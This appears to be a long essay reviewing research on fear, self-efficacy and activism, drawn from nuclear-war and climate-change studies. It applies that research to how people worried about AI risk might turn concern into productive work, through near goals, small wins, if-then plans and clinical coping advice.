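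### Why most people did nothing about the bomb

In the early 1980s the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott gave talks across the United States describing what a small nuclear warhead would do to the town she was speaking in. Activists called these talks "bombing runs", and thousands said one had brought them into the movement. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) that the method had stopped working. They reported that someone had interrupted one such talk to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

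Sandman and Valenti thought that most Americans had become numb because continuous fear of nuclear war was intolerable, and that more fear would only deepen the numbness. They called this a wager and admitted that research on fear appeals mostly suggested the opposite. But they argued that this research had tested mildly worried people on matters like brushing their teeth, and that nobody had studied people who were already terrified.

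The psychologist Susan Fiske thought the public's inaction needed no such explanation. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. About 77% supported a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Yet most people seldom worried about the subject, and few wrote letters, gave money or even signed a petition.

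Fiske pointed out that most people do very little about any political issue beyond voting, if they vote at all. She also found no evidence that they expected their actions to affect nuclear policy, and argued that if their actions would in fact have had no effect, their inaction was not irrational. Inaction on AI likewise does not show that fear has paralysed people, even though 73% of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival and hardly any of them campaign about it.

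People who are fatalistic about nuclear war can still differ in how they spend the time before it. In a preliminary survey that Fiske describes, Hamilton and colleagues identified a group they called altruistic fatalists, who believed that nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, but that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. Another group, the hedonists, thought that a probable war justified enjoying themselves now.

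### Activists and survivalists

Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983) compared antinuclear activists with the general public and with survivalists, who were building shelters and storing food to live through a war. The table summarises their findings. The public's view of its chances of survival comes from Gallup polls.

| | Activists | Survivalists | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear war | Higher | Higher | Lower |
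| Can citizens help to prevent it? | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Can people survive it? | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Worry | More | Little | Little |
| Typical action | Letters, donations, protests | Shelters, food stores | None |

Activists and survivalists both thought nuclear war relatively likely, so that belief alone can't explain why activists wrote to Congress and survivalists dug shelters. Each group did what it thought would work, and people who thought neither would work mostly did neither. Research on fear appeals would predict this pattern, which also suggests that beliefs about efficacy may influence which action people choose as well as whether they act.

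The survivalists show the risk of measuring a sense of agency too broadly. They scored low on questions about control over politics and, surprisingly, over their own lives, but were busier than most people. Something similar may happen with AI. Some people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups thought it was up to them to retrain. They were preparing to live through the change, but a survey of political activism would have counted them as passive.

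Besides differing from other people in efficacy, activists were more likely to think that citizens had a moral obligation to work against nuclear war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They still blamed governments for the danger. Someone who feels obliged to act may do so even with little hope of success, which could help explain campaigners like Yudkowsky.

These differences were hard to separate in smaller studies. *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985) compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 other people, most of them students on a course about social movements. The activists had a stronger sense of political efficacy, but they also thought war more likely and more destructive, reacted to it more emotionally and felt more responsible for preventing it. On average, they were about nine years older and had two more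 years of education. With so many differences and such a small sample, the study can't show which of them mattered.

### The kind of efficacy that goes with action

A general belief that one can control events poorly predicts who becomes an activist. *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism* (Schatz, 1991) cites a review of 30 studies that compared people's political activity with their belief that they controlled what happened to them. Nineteen studies found no relationship, five found, as expected, that people who felt more in control were more active, four found the opposite, and two had contradictory results. Scales of political efficacy, with statements such as "people like me don't have any say about what the government does", predicted activity better, but still inconsistently.

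Beliefs about nuclear war in particular were a better guide to activism than general political efficacy. Schatz lists eight studies that measured whether people thought they could reduce the threat of nuclear war. Five found that people who thought they could were more active against it, two had mixed results and one found no relationship. This link is the best replicated finding about efficacy in the research on nuclear war. Tyler and McGraw measured both general political efficacy and the belief that war was preventable, and found that the belief was more strongly associated with activism.

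Schatz then tested the distinction between people's belief that citizens can influence a policy and their belief that they can influence it themselves. He asked about nuclear war, the environment and a financial crisis at the University of Massachusetts. In general, activism on an issue was more closely related to beliefs about that issue than to beliefs about politics as a whole, and to beliefs about one's own actions than to beliefs about action in the abstract. By this reasoning, answers to Pew's question about how much control people have over AI in their own lives should only weakly predict whether they campaign. It would be better to ask the pharmacist whether she thinks her own evidence could influence the law on safety tests.

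These relationships are modest. In one study that Schatz cites, antinuclear activity correlated at 0.31 with people's belief in their own efficacy and at 0.29 with their belief in the group's. The first correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in activity. The two beliefs correlated strongly with each other (0.77), perhaps because people who say "I can have an impact" are often imagining themselves as part of a campaign.

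Belief in citizen action may also be a result of activism rather than its cause. Someone who joins a group, meets a senator and sees a local council pass a resolution may then come to believe that citizens can make a difference. Most of the studies cannot rule this out, because they asked about beliefs and past activity in the same questionnaire. Lee and Schofield (1989) measured beliefs first and then recorded who signed a petition for disarmament by both sides. Belief that one could affect the nuclear threat was associated with signing later, but general political efficacy was not. This is still a correlation, so it does not show that the belief led people to sign.

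In 1986, Wolf, Gregory and Stephan applied Rogers's protection motivation theory to nuclear war. According to Fiske, people who thought a war would be both severe and likely intended more strongly to take part in antinuclear activity. So did people who thought they were capable of political action and that it would work. These findings give some support to both halves of Rogers's theory, including the half about perceived danger, which favours Soares. But Wolf and colleagues were predicting intentions, and what happened after a famous television film suggests that intentions don't reliably predict behaviour.

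### *The Day After*

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and its aftermath. More than 80 million people watched it. The film was a good natural test of fear without efficacy, because it showed in detail what a war would do but not how to prevent one.

Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. In *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), they reported that people became more passive and depressed in their reactions, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions would have an effect. Yet people were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, particularly if they had watched the film.

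The gloom and lower sense of efficacy are consistent with LeCun's view, and the stronger intentions with Soares's. The result fits poorly with Witte's model, in which a greater threat and lower efficacy should both have pushed people towards avoidance. It suggests that a person can feel less able to influence something yet become more willing to try.

The film's own effect is uncertain. People who hadn't watched it changed in many of the same ways, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the controversy in the news, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Fiske, who drew on many studies of the film, instead concluded that it had essentially no effect on people's belief that they could influence issues of war and peace. The evidence that efficacy fell is therefore weaker than the evidence that people paid more attention to nuclear war, which studies repeatedly found.

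Little of this turned into political action. *Before and after the day after* drew on national telephone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast and on messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. It found no new crusade against nuclear weapons and no change in people's views on defence. If anything, the film slightly increased support for President Reagan, whose nuclear policies many activists opposed. Some people telephoned an antinuclear hotline or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, but Fiske says they mainly wanted information.

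Fiske offered an explanation that does not depend on efficacy. When an issue becomes prominent, people think about it more and respond more strongly in whatever direction they already leaned. Worried people become more worried and activists more active, while people who have never written to a politician still don't write. This agrees with the recent British experiment on petitions, in which conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. If Fiske's explanation is right, a frightening forecast should change behaviour mainly among people already inclined to act.

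Such effects may also fade. After the film, people paid more attention to nuclear war for only a few weeks. Long after the Cold War, Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans for *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*. They found that most did not think about the risk of nuclear attack at all, though some experts considered it higher than at the height of the Cold War.

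*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, came closer to a proper test. The researcher gave people material about nuclear arms control that aimed to frighten them, raise their sense of efficacy or simply inform them. The frightening material made women more likely to act, but men who received it were less likely to act than men who received either of the other two kinds. The dissertation attributes the men's result to how men learn to respond to fear. This is a single experiment, and differences between subgroups often fail to replicate. If this one is real, though, an average across men and women would hide two opposite effects.

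### Climate anxiety and eco-paralysis

The philosopher Glenn Albrecht used the word "eco-paralysis" for an inability to respond meaningfully to environmental problems. People with it may look apathetic even though they care a great deal. The psychiatrist Matteo Innocenti and his colleagues (2023) tried to explain how climate anxiety might cause both eco-paralysis and action.

Researchers surveyed 394 people in Italy about their climate anxiety, their general self-efficacy and how often they did things that help the environment. People whose worry about the climate interfered more with their thinking tended to do more for the environment. But they also tended to have lower self-efficacy, and people with lower self-efficacy did less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one extra point of anxiety directly raises a person's environmental activity by 0.30 points but also lowers her self-efficacy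 by 0.20 points. If each lost point of self-efficacy lowers her activity by 0.25 points, the drop in self-efficacy lowers it by 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 points. Her activity then rises by 0.25 points overall instead of 0.30.

On this account, a person can feel afraid and helpless at the same time. The same anxiety both motivates her and lowers her confidence, and what she does depends on which effect is larger. That would explain why some people in PauseAI's chat forum were both distraught and active.

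However, the evidence is thin. Innocenti and colleagues inferred eco-paralysis from the link between lower self-efficacy and less activity, rather than identifying anyone who was paralysed. They questioned each person only once, so low self-efficacy may have caused the anxiety. They also measured general confidence, which had little connection with activism in the older research on control. The direct link between anxiety and action has more support. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) cites other research in which more anxious people did more for the environment, along with some evidence that the link weakens when people are also very distressed.

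### Dire warnings and better futures

Experiments on climate messages can show cause and effect, at least for what people say. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) suspected that dire warnings make some people doubt climate change because the idea of innocent children suffering terribly conflicts with their belief that the world is basically fair. In their first experiment, 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. The hopeful ending made readers less sceptical, while the catastrophic one made students who strongly believed the world is fair more sceptical.

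In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched frightening videos about global warming. Those whose sentences had suggested a just world were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own carbon emissions. This is one of the clearest claims that alarm can backfire, but the evidence about willingness to act comes from only these 45 people.

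Later research has not established that dire messages backfire on people in general. Troy and colleagues describe one set of studies in which pessimistic messages led to stronger intentions than optimistic ones, and another in which neither threatening nor hopeful messages had much effect. They conclude that it would be a gross oversimplification to call either fear or hope always good or always bad. Feinberg and Willer may still be right about people who strongly believe the world is just. Their first experiment also fits the research on fear appeals, since people found the danger easier to believe when the article offered a solution.

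Hopeful messages can also provoke disbelief. Troy and colleagues assigned American adults to read about a future in which humanity fails to deal with climate change, one in which it succeeds, or both. They reasoned that people work harder for social change if they can imagine the result, but that readers who think success is unrealistic will silently argue with the message. The experiment found that the hopeful version had both benefits and risks, and such arguing could hinder the response the message was meant to produce. Readers' reactions also depended on their existing faith in government and in collective action. The researchers measured what people intended to do, so it is unclear whether any of them took more action.

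People who read a description of a good future with AI may doubt that it is possible, as many people doubt that humanity will stop climate change. Others may believe it is possible but not want it, like Katja Grace.

### What happened when people had to do some work

The largest experiment on climate messages covered 63 countries. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large team (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to a control group or to one of 11 short exercises and messages that experts had proposed. One presented the effects of climate change in the gloomy style of much news coverage. Others described successful collective action or asked people to write to someone in a future generation. The researchers measured four outcomes:

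| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it seem closer to home | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information on social media | Gloomy message | +12.1% |
| Work on a task that paid for trees | None | No increase, and several approaches reduced it |

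For the last outcome, people searched pages of numbers for the numbers that fitted a rule. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for one real tree. The gloomy message was the best of the 11 at making people willing to share information, but it reduced the number of pages they completed.

It is doubtful that fear produced talk instead of action because people lacked efficacy. Anyone who could read numbers could do the task, and the researchers guaranteed a tree for each page. Self-efficacy and response efficacy were therefore about as high as an experimenter can make them, and the fear-appeal models predict that a frightened person in that position should work harder. Perhaps a single tree seemed trivial beside a planetary disaster, which would resemble pseudoinefficacy. Or people may have been tired after the exercises, since the control group only had to read a short passage of fiction.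 Many people completed most of the pages anyway, which limited the room for improvement.

Telling people about successful collective action did not increase their work on the task either, but a task done alone at a screen is a poor test of a message about acting together. In a later American experiment with more than 31,000 people, Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 17 ways to encourage people to speak out, contact politicians or give money. The most consistently effective one stressed that collective action works and that taking part feels good, and it raised some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This is better evidence that efficacy matters for political action, but because the message made both claims at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

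The 63-country experiment is more trustworthy than Feinberg and Willer's because it was larger, and most of its effects were small. Writing a letter produced an increase, but it is unclear whether reading one would work as well. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under. Some read a factual report comparing a possible 2050 after strong climate policies with one after weak policies. Others read the same content in AI-written letters, written as if from an unnamed person in 2050 or from their own child, with details such as the child's name.

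The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies, or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Letters from the parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger. Both kinds also made the good future seem less likely, which might have offset any benefit from the empathy.

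This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to move people with vivid stories, but it has limits. The parents who didn't get a letter still read about climate change, so the experiment shows only that the letters did no detectably better than a report. Donations rose by an estimated 3 or 4 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9 or 10. As planned, Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of the future. That left 659 in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If the parents who stopped reading differed from those who continued, the groups were no longer fully random.

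Writing a letter to a future generation may still affect people more than reading one, because writers have to find their own reasons for caring rather than receive someone else's. Bandura would expect doing something to change people more than hearing about it, but nobody has compared the two directly with the same participants.

### How far AI resembles these threats

Ordinary people have less idea what to do about AI than about nuclear war or climate change, which limits how far these findings apply to it. Antinuclear campaigners could ask for a freeze, a single demand that most Americans supported. People worried about the climate can drive less or insulate their homes. Campaigners on AI disagree about whether to ask for safety tests, a pause or a ban, and no personal habit clearly reduces the risk of extinction. The studies of everyday environmental behaviour, including Innocenti's,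 are therefore weak guides to AI. The nuclear research is more relevant, because the actions most people could take against the bomb were political. Even so, the link between efficacy and activism may be weaker for AI, since someone could believe that citizens can influence policy and still not know which policy to support.

Disagreement among experts matters more. Nobody in the 1980s doubted that nuclear weapons existed or could destroy cities, and activists and other Americans had similar ideas of what a war would do. Beliefs about the severity of the threat could explain relatively little about who acted, leaving more for efficacy to explain. Field's survey shows much wider disagreement about AI, even among people who know the subject. As Soares says, many people may do nothing because they don't believe in the danger. Telling them what they can do would not help until they believe in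 it.

This also weakens the comparison with Feinberg and Willer. Someone who comes to doubt that the climate is warming after a frightening message has moved away from the evidence. But if a frightening message about AI makes her doubt that superintelligence will kill everyone, she may be avoiding her fear or she may have found a flaw in the argument. Researchers who counted every increase in scepticism about AI as a backfire would be assuming that the forecast was right.

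Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also in daily use. Many people who fear it use it at work or depend on a company that does, so they can gain a lot by carrying on as before. Rogers's theory takes such gains into account. Climate change is the better comparison here, since most people benefit from burning fossil fuels. Daily use also makes attention to AI less likely to fade within weeks, as attention to nuclear war did after *The Day After*. But people who use AI every day as a helpful, rather fallible assistant may find it harder to see as a threat.

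Finally, many forecasts put superintelligence within a few years or decades, and some give dates. Nuclear war could have come at any time, but people lived with the possibility for forty years, and most of their beliefs about it changed little. The climate experiments mostly described 2050 or future generations. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may find a letter from her child in 2050 irrelevant, so findings about such messages should apply least. A short timescale could also reduce response efficacy. The pharmacist may be confident that her evidence would eventually lead to compulsory tests, but she has much less reason to send it if she expects the danger in three years and the committee needs five to draft a law.

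## How concern can be turned into productive work

A person who fears superintelligent AI but doubts that she can do anything about it could wait until she feels more capable, or start working and hope the feeling follows. In Lee and Schofield's study of a disarmament petition, people who believed they could affect the nuclear threat were later more likely to sign, which suggests that some belief comes before action. But Bandura's patients, who feared snakes, gained the most confidence by handling one themselves, and Maier and Seligman came to think that animals have to learn that they have control. She probably needs some confidence to begin, but only enough for the first task, and finishing it may give her enough for the next.

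### Near goals and distant goals

Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, tested whether the distance of a goal affects this process in 40 children, about eight years old on average, who were very weak at subtraction and disliked it. A third could not solve any of the 25 problems on the first test. The researchers randomly assigned ten children to have no lessons. The other thirty taught themselves from the same 42 pages of material in half-hour sessions, but were given different suggested goals. The children were tested after four of the seven planned sessions.

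| Suggested goal | Material completed | Change in time spent on hard problems | Children who later chose to do subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 pages each session | 74% | +90% | 90% |
| All 42 pages by the end of the seventh session | 55% | +22% | About 40% |
| As many pages as possible | 53% | +39% | About 40% |
| No lessons | – | −27% | About 40% |

The near goal of six pages per session and the distant goal of 42 pages over seven sessions required the same pace. Yet the children with the near goal became better at subtraction and more confident than any other group, while those with the distant goal did no better than those with no goal. The near-goal group also completed significantly more pages than the group with no goal, but its lead over the distant-goal group was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

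Near goals also made the children's confidence more accurate. Children in the near-goal group correctly predicted whether they would solve a problem 80% of the time, compared with 51–60% in the other groups. Most errors were overestimates. Someone who wants to work on AI needs accuracy as much as confidence, because she could otherwise spend years on research she isn't good at.

Bandura and Schunk also concluded that confidence and performance raise each other, though they based this on correlations in small groups. Children who had mastered more of the material were more confident afterwards. Among the ten who had no lessons, those with more confidence kept trying for longer, although most of the problems were beyond them.

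Adults would probably gain less from being given near goals. The children had not yet learned to divide, so they couldn't work out that 42 pages meant six a day, whereas most adults break up a distant goal without help. A harder problem is that nobody has designed a course like this for people worried about AI. The children could trust that each page would bring them closer to knowing subtraction, because the researchers had designed the course that way, but a person can finish one task after another on AI without making a catastrophe any less likely.

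### Small wins

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick (1984) argued in *Small Wins* that people often fail to solve social problems because they describe them as too big. In his view, an alarming description makes people tense. Some tension improves performance, but too much harms it, and difficult tasks suffer sooner than easy ones. Very tense people notice less, fall back on whatever they learned first, and treat new situations like old ones. He concluded that it makes sense to call a problem serious when people already know what to do about it, but that when they don't, it is better to give them a smaller problem.

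This resembles Witte's model, in which fear helps only when people see something they can do, and frightened people who see no remedy avoid the subject. Weick worried instead that such people may work hard at the subject but think badly about it, for example by organising the kind of protest they already know how to run, whether or not it suits the problem.

Weick also thought that telling people they can make a difference might backfire. Someone who thinks a task is hopeless has little reason to feel nervous about it. If she comes to believe she might succeed, the outcome becomes uncertain as well as important, and her stress rises just when she most needs to think clearly. To avoid this, Weick recommended a task she can obviously manage.

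Karl Weick defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, he had a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He began with water pollution, because an obscure 80-year-old law allowed him to sue cities over it, and he announced five lawsuits on the agency's first day. Weick thought that wins like this attract allies and money, and show people which problem they could solve next. A campaign that has won one rule on water also keeps that rule if it loses the next case, whereas a campaign for a single great reform may end with nothing.

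Weick supported this mostly with success stories, and he did not compare them with small wins that led to nothing more. One story is also wrong. He describes a strike by astronauts on Apollo 13 in 1973, but that mission flew in 1970. He meant a crew on the Skylab space station, who later denied having gone on strike.

His best evidence comes from an economic study of five DuPont rayon factories between 1929 and 1960. Minor technical improvements, such as using forklift trucks, accounted for more than two thirds of the savings from technical change. But ten to fifteen years after a major change in technology, the factories had almost run out of minor improvements to make, so continued small improvements may depend on occasional major changes.

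### Steps that comfort and steps that matter

Small wins may make people feel better without reducing the danger. Weick describes how the community organiser Saul Alinsky got a demoralised neighbourhood group to picket for the return of a medical service for infants. Alinsky knew that the authorities would restore it if anyone asked. The victory gave the group new energy, but a telephone call would also have restored the service.

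Weick also praises the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team that won 59 of 60 games against teams with losing records but only 29 of 55 against teams with winning ones. Beating weak opponents can help a team become champions because the league counts those games too. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, a long record of easy wins may not help at all.

Weick could reply that people also learn from small wins, which he compares to miniature experiments that reveal allies and obstacles nobody could see beforehand. He also warns that small wins rarely lead in a straight line towards a goal, since each one changes the situation in which people attempt the next. This is a good reason not to plan every step in advance, but it also means that someone could drift from one achievable task to another and end up far from the problem that worried her.

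People worried about AI can check whether a step is likely to help by writing down how it is supposed to affect the outcome. A pharmacist giving evidence to a legislative committee, for example, might write that her evidence will persuade the committee's staff to add a clause to the law on safety tests, that the clause will make it harder for companies to explain away a bad result, and that a company will therefore hold back a dangerous model. Each link may be weak. But if she can't say what would happen after her own step, as when she shares an alarming article with friends who have already read it, the step is probably just a way to comfort herself.

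She should also ask whether someone else would do the same thing without her, which was the weakness of Alinsky's picket. If hundreds of people are already summarising AI news, another summary adds little, even if she writes it well. A step is worth more if someone who could use the result has asked for it, and if the result could change what she does next.

Some goals can't be reached by adding up small gains. A ban on superintelligence may achieve almost nothing if it binds only two of the three companies able to build it. People who want an effective ban can still take small steps, such as working out how inspectors would check that a data centre is complying, but these matter only if a government later decides to impose the ban. They are preparations for an opportunity, in the spirit of Ladish's advice to play to one's outs, and should not be counted as partial success.

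### If-then plans

Work, family and phone use can keep a person from even a well-chosen task. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) distinguish a goal intention, which names only the desired result, from an implementation intention, which also specifies when, where and how a person will act. "I want to help make AI safe" is a goal intention, while "If it is Tuesday and I have cleared the table after dinner, then I will open my draft and write one paragraph" is an implementation intention, or if-then plan. The plan links a situation to an action, so the person doesn't have to decide each week whether she feels like working. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting one's mind on action*, gives a similar example of a writer who plans to continue with her manuscript whenever she sits down at her computer.

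Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that such plans helped people reach their goals (*d* = 0.65). With an effect of that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. A larger review, *The when and how of planning* by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), covers 642 tests and reports effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the plan was meant to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better if they had the if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

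Planning is no substitute for caring about the result, so it should suit people who are already worried about AI but keep putting off doing anything about it. The closest test of this in politics is a British petition experiment, where helping people plan when, where and how they would sign was among the most effective ways of getting signatures.

Both reviews are by researchers who have spent much of their careers on the idea, and some large trials by others have found no clear benefit. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked several hundred gym members to plan their visits for the next two weeks, and they went no more often than members who made no plan. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues had thousands of college students schedule their study time online and sent them reminders, but the students' marks did not clearly improve.

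Years of work on AI differ greatly from exercise or study, where a person usually knows what she should be doing and only has to do it. Someone working on AI may not know, and an if-then plan would make her put in the hours on a useless question as reliably as on a good one. Based on the research, she has reason to expect a plan to help her start and resume after interruptions, but not much reason to expect it to last for years, so she should probably make a new one for each task.

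### Mental contrasting

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed mental contrasting, a technique that people often combine with if-then plans. A person names something she wants, vividly imagines how good it would be to have it, and then imagines the main obstacle in herself or her circumstances. She can then make an if-then plan to deal with that obstacle. If the pharmacist's obstacle is that she reads alarming news instead of writing, her plan might be "If I open a news site at my desk, then I will close it and reread my last paragraph". Guoxia Wang and colleagues (2021) pooled 21 studies of the combined technique and found an effect size of about 0.34.

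In experiments that Oettingen, Hyeon-ju Pak and Karoline Schnetter published in 2001, mental contrasting strengthened people's commitment to goals they expected to reach and weakened their commitment to goals they didn't. When people only daydreamed about success or only dwelt on the obstacles, their commitment depended much less on what they expected.

Oettingen's technique, in which a person imagines her wish fulfilled and then contrasts it with the obstacles, could discourage someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. If her wish is for humanity to survive, the technique should lead her to give up. If her wish is to send the committee two pages of evidence by the end of November, she probably expects to succeed, and it should make her more determined. Yudkowsky and Ladish give similar advice about choosing a goal one can affect, but Oettingen's experiments suggest a further use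 for the technique. A person can apply it to her current project every few months, and if her commitment fades, she may have learned something about the project's prospects that she had been avoiding.

### Whether acting eases distress

People with climate anxiety are often advised to join a campaign, on the theory that action relieves anxiety. Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, looked for evidence of this by asking 284 students in the United States about their climate anxiety, symptoms of depression and general anxiety, individual actions such as recycling, and collective actions such as joining protests.

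Students whose anxiety about the climate disturbed their sleep or concentration tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among those who had taken part in more collective action. For students who had taken little collective action, one extra point of climate anxiety on a five-point scale went with 3.3 more points on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 24. For those who had taken a lot, the difference was only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The link was not weaker among students who had taken more individual action.

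This result is fragile. Schwartz and colleagues ran eight tests, one for each combination of two aspects of climate anxiety, two kinds of action and two kinds of symptoms. Only this one was significant (*p* = 0.037), and it explained an additional 1.3% of the variation in depression. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three. The students were also surveyed only once, in late 2020, so the result may instead reflect depression keeping some of them from joining campaigns. Students who took more collective action were more anxious about the climate than the others and about as depressed.

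Some of the most distressed students seemed to want company more than persuasion. One wished there were "a climate change group or something" where she could talk to more people, but the pandemic made it hard to meet anyone. People who worry about AI and know no one else who does may be in a similar position.

Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, improved on a single survey by questioning young people in Britain three times in a year. At the start, 151 of them were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were not. The researchers compared how the two groups changed:

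| | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Activists and volunteers gained more | Still ahead, by less |
| General psychological distress | Fell more among activists and volunteers | No clear difference |
| Distress about the climate | Rose more among activists and volunteers | No clear difference from the start |
| Interference of climate worries with daily life | No clear difference | Fell more among activists and volunteers |

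If these changes came from the action, a campaigner may feel better in general while becoming more upset about the issue she campaigns on, and that distress may last for months. One young activist wrote of feeling "more empowered and involved, but also ever more daunted" by the scale of what had to happen. Social connection does not seem to explain the later relief. Activists and volunteers felt more connected to other people after six months, but the researchers found that this connection was associated with more climate distress at the end of the year, though also with greater wellbeing.

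The study can't show what happens when someone starts campaigning, because its activists and volunteers had chosen to get involved before it began. Only 127 of the 241 participants answered the final survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who had burnt out may have been the least likely to reply.

Other research suggests that a sense of agency does not guarantee peace of mind. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* reports that young adults more involved in activism had a stronger sense of efficacy but also worried more and had worse mental health. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, a review, found three studies in which hope or a sense of agency went with more anxiety, and two in which pessimism or low self-efficacy did. A sense of agency may even give people more to worry about, since someone who thinks she could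 help prevent a disaster can blame herself for not doing enough.

Activists can also burn out, becoming so exhausted by the strain of the work that they have to cut back or stop. Paul Gorski (2019) interviewed 30 racial justice activists in the United States who had burned out. They blamed overwork and hostility from opponents, but also conflict with other activists. Interviews with people who have burned out can't show how common burnout is, but they suggest that a worried person should choose her colleagues as carefully as her cause, and leave a group that treats exhaustion as proof of commitment.

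Relief is a poor reason for someone worried about AI to start working on the problem. She may feel some relief, but she should also expect to feel worse at times, particularly at first, and should judge the work by whether it is useful.

### What clinicians advise

People whose worry has become disabling may need help before they take on a project. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review by a psychiatrist in South Korea, outlines treatments for other kinds of anxiety that clinicians could adapt. It describes anxiety about AI as a response to stress that can worsen existing problems, not as a separate disorder.

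In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient learns to notice frightening thoughts, examine the evidence for them and consider alternatives. Someone convinced that AI will take over her whole job might conclude that it will take over only some of her tasks. If she has been avoiding AI tools, her therapist might have her try them gradually. These methods suit fears about work better than fears of extinction. A patient who spends a month using a chatbot to summarise documents may find that she can learn to use it, but she won't learn what a superintelligence would do. A therapist also can't easily judge whether her fear of extinction is out of proportion, because experts' estimates of the risk range from effectively zero to 99%.

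Acceptance and commitment therapy avoids this difficulty because the patient doesn't have to decide whether the forecast is true. She practises treating the forecast as a thought she is having, for instance by saying "I am having the thought that AI will kill us all". She then does something she values, such as writing to her representative or taking her children swimming, even though she still feels anxious.

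Jo also recommends choosing a few reliable sources of news about AI, limiting the time spent on them, and not checking them before bed. People who search repeatedly for reassurance tend to find more that frightens them. The review advises patients to keep up exercise and face-to-face contact, and warns against letting a chatbot replace friends or a therapist.

Hardly any of this has been tested on people who are anxious about AI. There is good evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy helps with anxiety disorders in general, but Jo describes intervention studies on AI anxiety as limited and says researchers still need to learn how well each approach works, and for whom. The advice about news and sleep is easy to try. A person who has barely slept for weeks, can't work or has thoughts of suicide should see a doctor or therapist now.

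### Ten hours a week for six months

Suppose the pharmacist can spare ten hours a week for six months. She could study machine learning, but after 260 hours she would still be a beginner. She could help with a campaign, where she would be about as useful as anyone else. Or she could use what she knows about drug trials, which few people who work on AI have run. She chooses the last option and settles on a question for the state committee drafting compulsory safety tests: should AI companies have to declare in advance which test results would stop them from releasing a model? In drug trials, researchers register the main outcome before they see the data, so that they can't pick a flattering one later.

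Her first task, which takes 26 hours, is to read the published safety reports of three recent AI models, check whether each company had said beforehand what result would block release, and write two pages on what she finds. She could fail in several ways and learn something from each. If the companies already do this, the law might only need to make it compulsory. If she can't tell from the reports, that is worth telling the committee. If she can't understand the reports, she needs a technical partner or a different question. A task such as "raise awareness of AI risk" would teach her much less, because almost any result would look like success.

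A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why such a test is worth a tenth of her time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the project would be useful, and that 260 hours on it would be worth 100 points if so and nothing if not. Spending those hours on her professional association's campaign would be worth 40 points for certain. Without a test, she should join the campaign, because the project is worth only 30 points on average. If she can reliably learn from the first task whether the project would be useful, she can spend the remaining 90% of her time on the better option, which is worth an average of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 36, or about 52 points. If she learns nothing from the task, she can spend the remaining time on the campaign, which is worth 36 points. No real test is perfectly reliable, but a promising project that will probably fail is often worth a short test even when it isn't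 yet worth six months.

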